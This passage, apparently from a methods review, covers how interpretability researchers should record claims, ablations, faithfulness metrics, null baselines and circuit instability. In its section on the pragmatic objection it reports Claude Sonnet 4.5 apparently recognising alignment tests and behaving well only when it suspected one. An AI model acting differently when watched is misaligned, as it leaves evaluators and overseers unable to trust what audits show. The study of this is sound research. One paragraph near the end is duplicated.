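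Items 5 and 7 would improve most papers on their own. Items 2 to 4 only work if everyone grades words the same way, and the checklist conflicts with the audit's codebook. The checklist uses "X encodes Y" as its example of a claim that needs only association, while the codebook treats "encodes" as a marker of the top level. A researcher who trains a probe and writes "layer 8 encodes plurality" passes the checklist, but the audit would have scored the same sentence as two levels too strong. The checklist also classes interchange interventions, which swap part of the activations between two inputs, as counterfactual, while the codebook classes them as interventional.

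It is easy to use "encodes" without defining it, and this has happened even in writing about this problem. Readers may not agree on what the word means, so a record needs to define its verbs. It could do this with MIAME's triplets, for instance, where the value for "encodes" might be "a linear classifier reads the property from layer 8 with 92% accuracy on new text". In most cases, though, it would be simpler to write "is decodable from" instead of "encodes".

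### Validation scores and identification assumptions

A carefully worded claim can still rest on unstated conditions. Lin and Liu (2026) address this problem in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, which they summarize as "Validation is not identification." A validation score, such as the 87% faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit, measures what happened when researchers intervened. An *identification assumption* is a condition that must hold for this result to support the causal claim. One such condition is that ablating some heads does not activate others that are normally inactive, and the score could be 87% whether or not this holds.

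Lin and Liu take the idea from econometrics. An economist who claims that a training course raised wages has to explain why the people who took it are comparable to those who did not. Other economists may reject the explanation, but they know what to argue about. Lin and Liu ask interpretability researchers to routinely state the conditions their claims depend on, without requiring any particular statistical framework.

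They list the usual assumptions for four families of methods. In one of these, causal abstraction, researchers write down a small causal model of a task, for example one with two yes-or-no variables, and search the network for parts that behave like those variables. They then swap the corresponding activations between inputs and check whether the output changes as the small model predicts. The alignment score is the share of these predictions that are correct.

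| Method | Usual score | Assumptions behind the causal claim | Why the score is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the logit difference | The circuit includes every causal pathway. Patching does not activate dormant pathways. The metric captures the behaviour | The effect may flow through a parallel or dormant pathway |
| Sparse autoencoders | Change in behaviour when a feature is steered | The SAE recovers the model's own features. They do not divide into simpler ones. Each stands for one concept. No causally relevant feature is missing | Steering shows that a feature affects behaviour, not that it is a basic unit |
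| Causal abstraction | Alignment score | The correspondence survives intervention. The search finds a real alignment | The search may find a spurious alignment that scores well |
| Probing with ablation | Effect of the ablation | The concept sits in a few neurons or a small subspace. Ablation removes all of it. The change in behaviour reflects the concept | A null result may mean that the concept is spread widely |

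Research has already challenged some of these assumptions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a subspace can act through a dormant pathway, although *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes that such cases are illusions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that SAE features often break down into simpler ones.

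Lin and Liu list assumptions by method, but the assumptions a researcher needs depend on the claim. Saying "these 26 heads are how the model does the task" requires the circuit to include every pathway, whereas saying "patching head 9.9 lowers the logit difference on these sentences" does not. Copying the full list into every paper would soon produce boilerplate, a risk that Lin and Liu acknowledge. A record should instead attach each assumption to the claim that depends on it, so that weakening a claim shortens the list.

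Their disclosure rule has five parts:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only an association.
2. If it is causal, name the identification strategy that supports it.
3. Include a numbered section of identification assumptions, with what each asserts, why it is plausible and what evidence there is for it.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of how the conclusions change if it is violated, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
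5. Discuss how the conclusions change if key assumptions fail.

The last option in the fourth part makes the rule practical to follow. Researchers often cannot test an assumption, but they can nearly always name a result that would undermine it, and a later team can then look for that result. Engineers need the fifth part because it shows what remains usable if an assumption turns out to be false.

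### Two audits of disclosure

Lin and Liu support their proposal with two audits. In the first, one coder examined ten well-known papers, including their main text. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. Five treated a validation score as causal support without distinguishing the two, and three more did so in part. The remaining two, both critiques of existing methods, made the distinction clearly. The ten papers were selected deliberately, so the counts can't be generalized to the whole field.

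In the second audit, two coders assessed 30 papers, and the headline result is that none has a dedicated section on assumptions. This is the audit's weakest finding, although Lin and Liu call it the robust one. The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method. An abstract would hardly ever reveal whether the main text has such a section, so the count would have been close to zero whatever the papers contained. The coders also found that between 19 and 26 papers substituted a validation score for an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Agreement on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions was low (Cohen's kappa 0.26, where 0 is chance-level agreement). This may only show how hard disclosure is to judge from an abstract, though Lin and Liu take it as a sign that disclosure is hard to recognise in current papers.

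Several of their descriptions of older work do not match the originals:

- Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues patched ten attention heads. Wang and colleagues ran path patching on every head, and their circuit has 26.
- They write that Wang and colleagues "never engaged with" the possibility of parallel pathways. In fact Wang and colleagues introduce their completeness test with an example of two identical circuits running in parallel, of which a faithfulness test would need to find only one. The backup name movers, which they also discovered, are a clear case of such a pathway.
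- They write that Makelov and colleagues assumed the patched subspace was the sole driver of the effect. The point of that paper is to warn against this assumption. The reference list also names Atticus Geiger as one of its authors, although Geiger was the lead author of the search method that it criticises.
- They place the features in *Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in GPT-2. The features come from a one-layer transformer.

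These errors lower confidence in how the individual papers were graded, but they do not affect the argument that causal claims need assumptions, which does not depend on any count. The most instructive error concerns Wang and colleagues, who tested an assumption and reported that it failed the hardest test. The audit still classed them as having substituted a score for an assumption. They had not put the test under a heading that a coder would recognise. If they had used a record with a fixed place for each assumption and its test result, they would have received credit for the test.

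### The pragmatic objection

Some researchers doubt that any of this is necessary if a method works. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), from Nanda's team, argues that researchers should judge interpretability by its results on concrete tasks that stand in for a real goal. Its main example is Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0%, apparently because the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the activations associated with this recognition while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. They had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model, and a direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts did better than SAE features.

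The objection has some force. The Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations, but says it learned far more from trying SAEs on tasks. For instance, it had predicted that probes built on SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar data. Testing showed that this was mostly false, which a list of assumptions would not have revealed.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out other explanations that would also succeed there but fail on the real goal. They cite the same disappointing SAE probes, where the training data had not determined which features should carry over to new data. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) makes the related argument that someone who does not know why a fix works cannot tell when it will stop working.

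The Sonnet 4.5 example supports the reply. In a footnote, the Google DeepMind team raises the possibility that the subtracted direction also contains concepts related to misalignment. Subtracting it might then cause bad behaviour that the model would never have shown outside a test. The team does not think this happened but considers it important to check. The 8% figure estimates how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test only if the direction affects nothing except the recognition of tests. This is an identification assumption, though the team does not call it one. If it is false, the figure could be an artefact of the intervention, so an auditor deciding whether to approve a release would want to know whether it holds.

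The pragmatic view is a good reason to keep some records short. "Subtracting this direction raised the measured rate from 0% to about 8% on these tests" is an interventional claim with few assumptions, and an engineer may need nothing more. Lin and Liu would also exempt papers that avoid causal language. The longer list of assumptions is needed when someone takes the 8% to describe how the model behaves in ordinary use.

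### A claim rewritten as a record entry

The codebook gives "These heads perform the IOI task" as an example of top-level wording. The sentence is a natural enough summary of Wang and colleagues' circuit, but "perform" could mean that the heads are sufficient, necessary, or the only ones involved. The entry below is limited to what the evidence supports. As before, $F(M)$ and $F(C)$ are the average logit differences of the full model and the circuit.

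| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With every attention head outside the circuit ablated, these 26 heads retain 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on indirect object identification |
| Level | Intervention, averaged over sentences |
| Estimand | $F(C)/F(M)$, measured as $3.10/3.56$ |
| Meaning of "ablated" | Replaced with the average activation over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names |
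| Alternatives not ruled out | Other sets of heads, including a smaller circuit that came closer to the full model's score |
| Assumption 1 | The logit difference captures the task. *If false:* the claim covers only the choice between the two names |
| Assumption 2 | The averages remove the information about which name repeats and leave the rest of the computation undisturbed. *If false:* the 87% partly reflects the ablation |
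| Left intact | All MLPs, without most of which the model fails the task |
| Not claimed | That the model uses only these heads. *Evidence against:* a greedy search found knockouts after which circuit and model differed by up to 3.09 |
| Applies to | GPT-2 small, sentences from the 15 templates |

Every number in the entry comes from the original paper. The main work is deciding which claim each fact bears on. The greedy search, for example, counts against "these heads are the mechanism" but not against the claim in the top row, so the entry lists it beside the stronger claim. The backup name movers don't affect the 87%, but they do affect any claim about how much a single name mover contributes. Such a claim would need its own entry, which would list the absence of compensation as an assumption and the backup heads as evidence that the assumption fails.

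## Recording interventions and their results

The 87% in the entry above comes from one experiment, and anyone who wants to check it needs to know how Wang and colleagues ran that experiment. An intervention entry therefore needs to state which component the researchers intervened on, what they did to it, where the replacement values came from, which inputs they used and how they scored the output. It also needs to include baselines, the size and uncertainty of the effect, and any side effects on the model's other abilities.

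### Component, method and replacement values

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders break an ablation down into six choices:

1. the size of the units (layers, heads, neurons or SAE features)
2. whether to ablate a node, an edge between two nodes, or a whole path from input to output
3. the replacement value (zero, random noise, an average, or the activation from another input, which they call resampling)
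4. whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
5. whether to remove the signal from a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
6. whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it

In a comparison of seven well-known studies, no two had made the same six choices, so faithfulness scores from different papers are rarely comparable as reported.

Whether researchers ablate a node or an edge determines how far the change spreads. Ablating a head as a node replaces its output for every later component that reads it, while ablating an edge replaces that output for only one chosen component.

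The replacement value determines which information an ablation removes. Zero removes everything the component was carrying, while an average or a resampled activation removes only what varies between inputs. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny transformer made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a network's weights. At each position, the program computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection, or edge, carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Resampling replaces these values with identical ones, so the edge looks unnecessary, but the program fails when they are set to zero. The same program therefore has two "correct" circuits, one for each kind of ablation. Earlier researchers had graded three automatic circuit-finding methods against the zero-ablation circuit, and all three had seemed to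 fall short, but the methods themselves used resampling or approximated it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and graded all three against the resampling circuit, which all three recovered perfectly.

The replacement value also changes the score that a useless circuit would get. In another test by Miller and colleagues, a model has to name an athlete's sport from three possible answers. When they replaced every activation with an average, the model was right about a third of the time, as expected from guessing. When they resampled from a prompt about another athlete, who always played a different sport, accuracy fell to 0% because the replacement activations pointed to a wrong answer. A record should therefore include the score of the fully ablated model, since a reader might otherwise assume that a useless circuit would score at chance.

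### Formulas for effects, faithfulness, necessity and minimality

The patching effect $\Delta_F(k)$ defined earlier is in the units of the metric, usually logits. To compare effects across prompts or models, researchers divide it by the gap that the patch could have closed:

$$R(k) = \frac{F_{\text{patched}} - F_{\text{corrupted}}}{F_{\text{clean}} - F_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the patch recovered none of the clean behaviour, and 1 means it recovered all of it. If the corruption barely lowered the model's score, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio is meaningless, so the record needs all three scores as well as $R$.

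For whole circuits, let $F(S)$ be the average score when only the components in $S$ keep their normal activations and the researchers ablate the rest. $F(M)$ is then the full model's score and $F(\varnothing)$ the fully ablated model's. Two definitions of faithfulness are in use:

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}.$$

The two measures give the same result only if the fully ablated model scores zero. With the indirect-object figures of 3.10 and 3.56, the first measure gives 87%. The second would give 82% if the fully ablated model scored 1, and 90% if it scored −1.

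Faithfulness can exceed 100% under either definition. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), which follows a definition by Marks and colleagues, reports faithfulness scores from 0.07 to 3.48 for circuits that process ambiguous sentences. A score of 3.48 is worse than 1 because the circuit overshoots the model it is supposed to match. In that study, adding features brought faithfulness towards 1, but not steadily, so a larger circuit can score worse than a smaller one.

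Faithfulness in this sense tests *sufficiency*, which is whether the circuit can produce the behaviour without the other components. *Necessity* requires that the behaviour disappear without the circuit. Miller and colleagues list four ways to test a circuit, two for sufficiency and two for necessity.

| Question | Input | Intervention | Result if the claim holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Clean | Ablate everything outside the circuit | Behaviour remains |
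| Sufficiency | Corrupted | Restore clean activations inside the circuit | Behaviour returns |
| Necessity | Clean | Ablate the circuit | Behaviour disappears |
| Necessity | Corrupted | Restore clean activations outside the circuit | Behaviour stays absent |

In symbols, sufficiency is $F(C) \approx F(M)$ and necessity is $F(M \setminus C) \approx F(\varnothing)$. Ablating everything outside the circuit is a stricter test of sufficiency than restoring the circuit's activations from a clean run, because those activations already contain whatever the rest of the model contributed to them. Restoring the last few heads before the output can therefore give a strong result even if all the interesting computation happened earlier.

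*Minimality* requires that the circuit contain no passengers. Lan and colleagues write it as a condition on every component $k$: removing $k$ must make the circuit match the model less well. If $D$ measures the mismatch,

$$D(M, C \setminus \{k\}) > D(M, C) \quad \text{for all } k \in C.$$

This has two weaknesses. It sets no threshold, so a component that changes the result by a hair passes. It also rejects real components that have backups, because removing any one of them changes little. Wang and colleagues had met this problem with the name movers, and their version lets the researcher first remove some other set $K$ of circuit components:

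$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(C \setminus (K \cup \{k\}))\big| > \tau \quad \text{for some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{k\}.$$

A backup head counts if it matters once the others are removed. The record has to give $K$ and the threshold $\tau$ for each component, because the test can't be repeated without them.

### How far the indirect-object score moves

Miller and colleagues re-tested the indirect-object circuit under several combinations of these choices. Wang and colleagues had ablated nodes at specific token positions, replacing activations with averages, and got a score of 87%. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores, with a median well over 100% when the ablations were at specific token positions. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because the circuit is defined by edges and token positions, which arguably makes this the fairest test of it. Resampling gave lower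 scores than averaging, though the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. Across the combinations, some scores were above 100% and others were below 0%, where the circuit's output favors the wrong name.

Scores also rose with the number of three-name sentences used to compute the average activations, and they were higher for sentences in which the repeated name comes first.

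Even the order of averaging and taking the percentage changed the result. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then took the percentage. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives much higher scores. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.5 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 98%, while averaging the two percentages gives 294%, because dividing by 0.1 makes the second prompt's score 500%. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

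The spread between prompts may be the most important of these results for reuse. Scores for the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and an engineer who needs it to work on a particular input can't tell this from the 87% average. If the record keeps the score for each prompt, later readers can recompute the average either way and look at the worst cases.

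The 87% is still a valid result of the experiment that Wang and colleagues ran. Miller and colleagues don't think there is a single correct method. They recommend that researchers test edges if they make claims about edges, and otherwise choose the ablation that fits the question. Zero ablation suits a circuit that is supposed to determine whether the model outputs a name at all, while average ablation suits one that only has to determine which name. A later section covers what happens when many such choices vary together.

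### When a patch works on a direction the model does not use

Researchers often want something finer than a head or a layer, such as a single direction in a layer's activations. To patch a direction $v$ of length 1, they move the activation along $v$ until its component in that direction equals the one from another input:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + \big(v^\top h' - v^\top h\big)\,v.$$

Makelov and colleagues show how this can change the output even if the model doesn't use $v$. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs the third value plus twice the second, which equals $x$. The first hidden value isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

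Patching the direction halfway between the first two values from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the hidden values from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This matches the output for an input of 5, even though the patch doesn't change the third value, the only one that normally carries the input to the output. The difference between the inputs comes from the disconnected first value and reaches the output through the dormant second value.

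The same thing happened in GPT-2 small. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that signals to the name movers whether the repeated name came first or second, and used an optimiser to find the direction whose patch had the largest effect. They searched the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to. They measured success as the percentage by which a patch reduced the logit difference. At 100%, the right name's logit is no longer higher than the wrong name's on average.

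| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Entire layer 8 MLP | −8% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

Patching a single direction in the MLP had a large effect, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly helped the model. Most of the direction's effect vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the part that later components cannot read, even though that part had no effect by itself. An MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden values but writes only 768 numbers, so the rest of the model cannot read at least three quarters of its dimensions. This gives an optimiser plenty of room to find a direction that combines readable and unreadable parts. The residual-stream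 direction passed the same check, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as faithful to the model's computation.

Whether or not "illusion" is the right word for such cases, a record should include how the researchers found the direction, the effect of patching the whole component, and the effect after removing the disconnected part. Measuring the two effects takes two more runs, which in this case would have been enough to reveal a possible problem.

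The MLP direction may still be useful to an engineer, since patching it does change the output. Makelov and colleagues show that this kind of patch is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of the model's weights, like those researchers use to change a stored fact. Such an edit can succeed in a layer where the fact was never stored, so its success is good evidence that editing the layer can control the output, but poor evidence that the fact is stored there.

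### Choosing the metric: a hypothetical triage audit

Lan and colleagues use an invented medical case to show why the metric matters. A hospital uses a language model to read short patient descriptions and label possible heart attacks as urgent. Researchers use activation patching and report that certain components do the reasoning behind the label. If they are right, developers could retrain or prune only those components when clinical guidelines change.

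The auditors first define the expected behaviour as answering "urgent" for symptoms such as chest pressure with pain radiating down the arm. They fix the model version, random seeds, code and test set. They read the corrupted prompts, which replace the key symptoms with other realistic phrases, and confirm that the text stays fluent and that the model gives fewer correct labels. They retrace how the researchers narrowed the effect down from layers to heads and token positions. Finally, they run the clean, corrupted and patched versions, reproduce the main plots on fresh prompts with new seeds, and find no problems at any step.

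The auditors then notice that the study measured success only by the probability of "urgent". When they recompute the results with the logit difference between "urgent" and "non-urgent", several components that had looked important have a negligible or negative effect. They reject the central claim and ask the researchers to repeat the study with a better metric.

Lan and colleagues give no numbers, so the ones here are hypothetical. Before a patch, the model gives "urgent" a probability of 20%, "non-urgent" 10%, and all other words 70%. After the patch, the probabilities are 30%, 30% and 40%. The probability of "urgent" has risen by half, but it now equals that of "non-urgent", so the logit difference has fallen from 0.69 to 0. The patch made the model more likely to answer with one of the two labels but worse at choosing between them.

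The case is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Lan and colleagues are also a little too quick to treat the logit difference as the right metric. If the hospital's software raises an alarm whenever the probability of "urgent" passes 25%, the probability is what matters to patients, and the patch in the example does trigger an alarm. The record should give the metric, the reason for choosing it, and preferably the logits and probabilities of both labels, so that an auditor can compute either measure without rerunning the model.

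### Null baselines

A high score means little if the same analysis gives a similar score where there is nothing to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature from texts that activated it. To score each description, the researchers marked words in other texts and asked the language model to judge from the description whether those words activated the feature.

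In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Only a control in which every occurrence of a word received fresh random numbers scored near chance. The features in random networks were mostly simple, such as one in layer 24 that responded to the word "tasks". A random network still treats the same word much the same way each time, so an SAE can find a unit for that word, and a description of that unit will be accurate. A high score therefore doesn't show that training put the feature there.

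Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if features become more abstract, but not in random models. They conclude that the usual average scores miss this difference, not that SAEs find nothing in trained models.

Heap and colleagues' paper led to a public exchange on X, which Lan and colleagues cite as an example of useful discussion outside papers. Its co-author Lucy Farnik took part, as did the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks, who wrote that "this experiment has been done at least 3 times". Some earlier comparisons had come out differently. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers well, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models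 than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond in their paper that they too saw a larger gap in small models, and that chess differs from language, where many concepts are rare and line up with particular words. These results are compatible, since whether a random network can match a trained one seems to depend on the model, the data and the metric. Researchers therefore have to run a null baseline on their own set-up rather than take one from another paper.

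Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turn this into a general test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The proposed test runs the same interpretability method on $B$ null models, such as copies of the network with random weights. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the real model and $T^{(b)}$ the score on null model $b$, then

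$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T^{(b)} \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

Méloux and colleagues compared probes on BERT, an older language model from Google, with probes on 100 randomly reinitialised copies of it. Probes trained to tell positive from negative film reviews beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer of BERT, but they weren't significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because much of it is available from the individual words before any processing, and a probe on a random network can decode it too. The comparison tests what training added rather than what a probe can decode.

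The record should therefore also state which null was used. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe could have fitted arbitrary labels, while reinitialising one block of the network tests whether that block contributes. For a circuit, an obvious null is a random set with the same number of heads.

Méloux and colleagues point out that 20 null models are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value with $B$ null models is $1/(B+1)$. This holds for a single planned test, but if researchers scan all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, about seven would pass at 0.05 by chance. The simplest correction, dividing 0.05 by 144, would require 2,879 null models. Comparing each head with the *largest* effect anywhere in each null model again requires only 20. Either way, the record has to include how many components the researchers examined. Passing is also weak evidence for an explanation,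 as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, because several incompatible explanations can all outperform a random network.

### Uncertainty and stopping early

Researchers usually run an intervention on a sample of prompts and report the average. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats this average as an estimate of a precisely stated quantity,

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\big[Y(X, I)\big].$$

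Here $X$ is an input drawn from a stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$, $I$ is an intervention drawn from a stated distribution $\Pi$, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1. For patching, $Y$ is the recovery ratio $R$, with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 counted as 1.

The distribution of interventions can matter as much as the choice of inputs. Asiaee removed half the units in one layer of a small image classifier, then checked how often the reduced network agreed with the original when some internal values in both were swapped between images. With the best removal method, the networks agreed in 99% of cases when each value was swapped 10% of the time, but in 69% when each was swapped half the time.

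If researchers fix the number of prompts $n$ in advance, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple confidence interval. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat\theta - \theta| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Suppose a score between 0 and 1 averages 0.87 over 100 prompts. For 95% confidence, $\delta = 0.05$ and the bound is about ±0.14, so the true average could be anywhere from 0.73 to 1. To get to ±0.05, one needs about 738 prompts. (This calculation doesn't apply to the 87% for the indirect-object circuit, because a ratio of logit differences has no upper or lower limit.)

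The interval is valid only if researchers don't use interim results to decide when to stop. If they check after every batch and stop when the result looks good, they have many chances to get a good result by luck. Asiaee addresses this with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, *all* contain the true value, however often researchers check. The simplest version divides the 5% error allowance $\delta$ among all possible stopping points, giving the $n$th a share of $\delta_n = 6\delta/(\pi^2 n^2)$. This makes the intervals wider. In the example above, the bound at 100 prompts grows from ±0.14 to about ±0.26.

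A better version uses betting. For each candidate value $m$ of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against $m$ on every new prompt. If $m$ is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler's money *ever* reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The interval contains every $m$ against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 units. When scores vary little from prompt to prompt, the interval excludes wrong values quickly.

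Asiaee applied both versions to circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, restoring each circuit's clean activations in corrupted prompts. After 2,000 prompts, the simple bound was about ±0.070 and the betting bound about ±0.005. The last two columns give the number of prompts needed to certify, with the betting version, that average recovery was at least 0.90 or 0.95.

| Heads in circuit | Average recovery | Prompts to certify 0.90 | Prompts to certify 0.95 |
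|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The statistics are practical to compute, at least on a model this small. With the simple bound, none of the five circuits reached 0.95 within 2,000 prompts.

The results are weaker evidence about the circuits. None of the circuits tested is the full set of 26 heads. The three-head circuit consists of name movers, which are near the output, and their restored activations already include the effects of earlier heads. A recovery of 96% is therefore compatible with the three heads doing only the last step. Cutting the scores off at 0 and 1 also hides overshooting, which Miller and colleagues found to be common, because a prompt with 300% recovery counts as perfect. Asiaee states that the method reliably estimates a chosen quantity but can't show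 that the quantity captures the mechanism. Lin and Liu draw the same distinction between validation and identification, and it still applies when the interval is narrow.

Asiaee's framework also lets researchers concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, then reweight the results to estimate the original average. This brought little benefit in the image-classifier tests. Plain random sampling needed the least testing at the median, both to certify good explanations and to rule out bad ones, although the second comparison was close and there were only five runs per method. Reweighting is still useful because auditors will look for failures anyway, and without it their average would be too pessimistic. An entry should record whether the sampling was adaptive and when the researchers decided to stop.

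### Side effects on other tasks

All the measurements so far concern the behaviour the researchers set out to explain, but a component can also affect other behaviours. In the triage example, the developers want to retrain or prune the components behind the "urgent" label. If those components also help the model recognise a stroke, a pruned model could pass every heart-attack test and still be more dangerous than before.

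The entry should therefore give the model's scores on a few other tasks before and after the intervention. For ordinary text, researchers can report how much the intervention changes the model's predicted probabilities overall, for instance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The tasks should test closely related behaviours as well as general ability, since an average over unrelated text could hide a serious loss in one area. This check matters most for node ablations, because they alter the input of every later component that reads the node.

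Lan and colleagues also suggest checking the other direction, that changes *outside* the circuit do not affect the behaviour by a similar amount. If they do, the circuit isn't specific to the behaviour, even if its own effect is large. An auditor may be satisfied with this second check, but an engineer who plans to prune the components needs both. If the record lists side effects as "not tested", the engineer should run those tests before pruning.

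## Recording analysis choices and how far they change the answer

A record could describe an intervention in full and still make a finding look more certain than it is, because it covers only one *specification*, or complete set of analysis choices. Another competent researcher might choose a different metric, cut-off or set of prompts and report a different circuit. The record therefore has to list the choices behind a claim and, for those that matter, show what happens to the claim under reasonable alternatives.

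### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can fit a task, as the naive indirect-object circuit showed. An explanation is *non-identifiable* if even unlimited data could not distinguish it from the alternatives. For example, one network might compute the rule "true if exactly one of A and B is true" as "A or B, but not both", and another as "A without B, or B without A". Both give the same output for every input, so nobody could tell them apart from outputs alone.

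Looking inside a network doesn't always identify a single explanation of how it works. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical rules and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that made no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

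Bayat Makou and colleagues themselves looked for the same problem in language models. They used a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C, and has to produce D. They ran an automatic circuit-finding method on five Pythia models, using rare words for some circuits and common words for others, and obtained 75 circuits. To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

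$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Edge overlap is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common. For circuits from different frequency bands, the average ranged from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest. These values are weak evidence that the models process rare and common words differently, because repeated runs within one band gave values only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. Edges that appeared for only one band also helped on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also built small models that used two different mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference.

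Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the method was sampling from a set of interchangeable circuits. A record could therefore describe the mechanism correctly but list edges that the next researcher won't find.

### How much the estimates move

Circuits can also differ because the estimates are noisy, a problem that more data or a better method might remove. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the effect of each edge in GPT-2 small exactly, one input at a time, and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean. Exact measurement is too slow for most purposes, so researchers commonly use edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP estimates the effects of all edges at once from gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes with small changes in activations. With EAP, the standard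 deviation often exceeded the mean.

Circuit-finding methods of this kind average the scores over many prompts and keep the highest-scoring edges. A small change in the averages can push many edges across the cut-off. When Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts 100 times and repeated the whole procedure, the resulting circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of equal size with that index share about 72% of their edges.

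Changing the settings had a larger effect. In one task, the model has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Two variants of EAP found different circuits for this task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The circuits had 28 and 10 edges and a Jaccard index of only 0.086, so they must have shared three edges. Each circuit's answer differed from the full model's on about a fifth of the inputs, so neither circuit was clearly better.

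Méloux and colleagues also report an overlap index of 0.071 for indirect object identification, where the two circuits have nine and six edges and share one. This is weaker evidence of instability because each circuit disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs, and two circuits that fail on most inputs would be expected to overlap little.

Those circuits have nine and six edges and share one. Both disagreed with the full model on 69% of inputs, so their low overlap is not surprising.

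Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, a threshold the average circuit in their own study would not meet.

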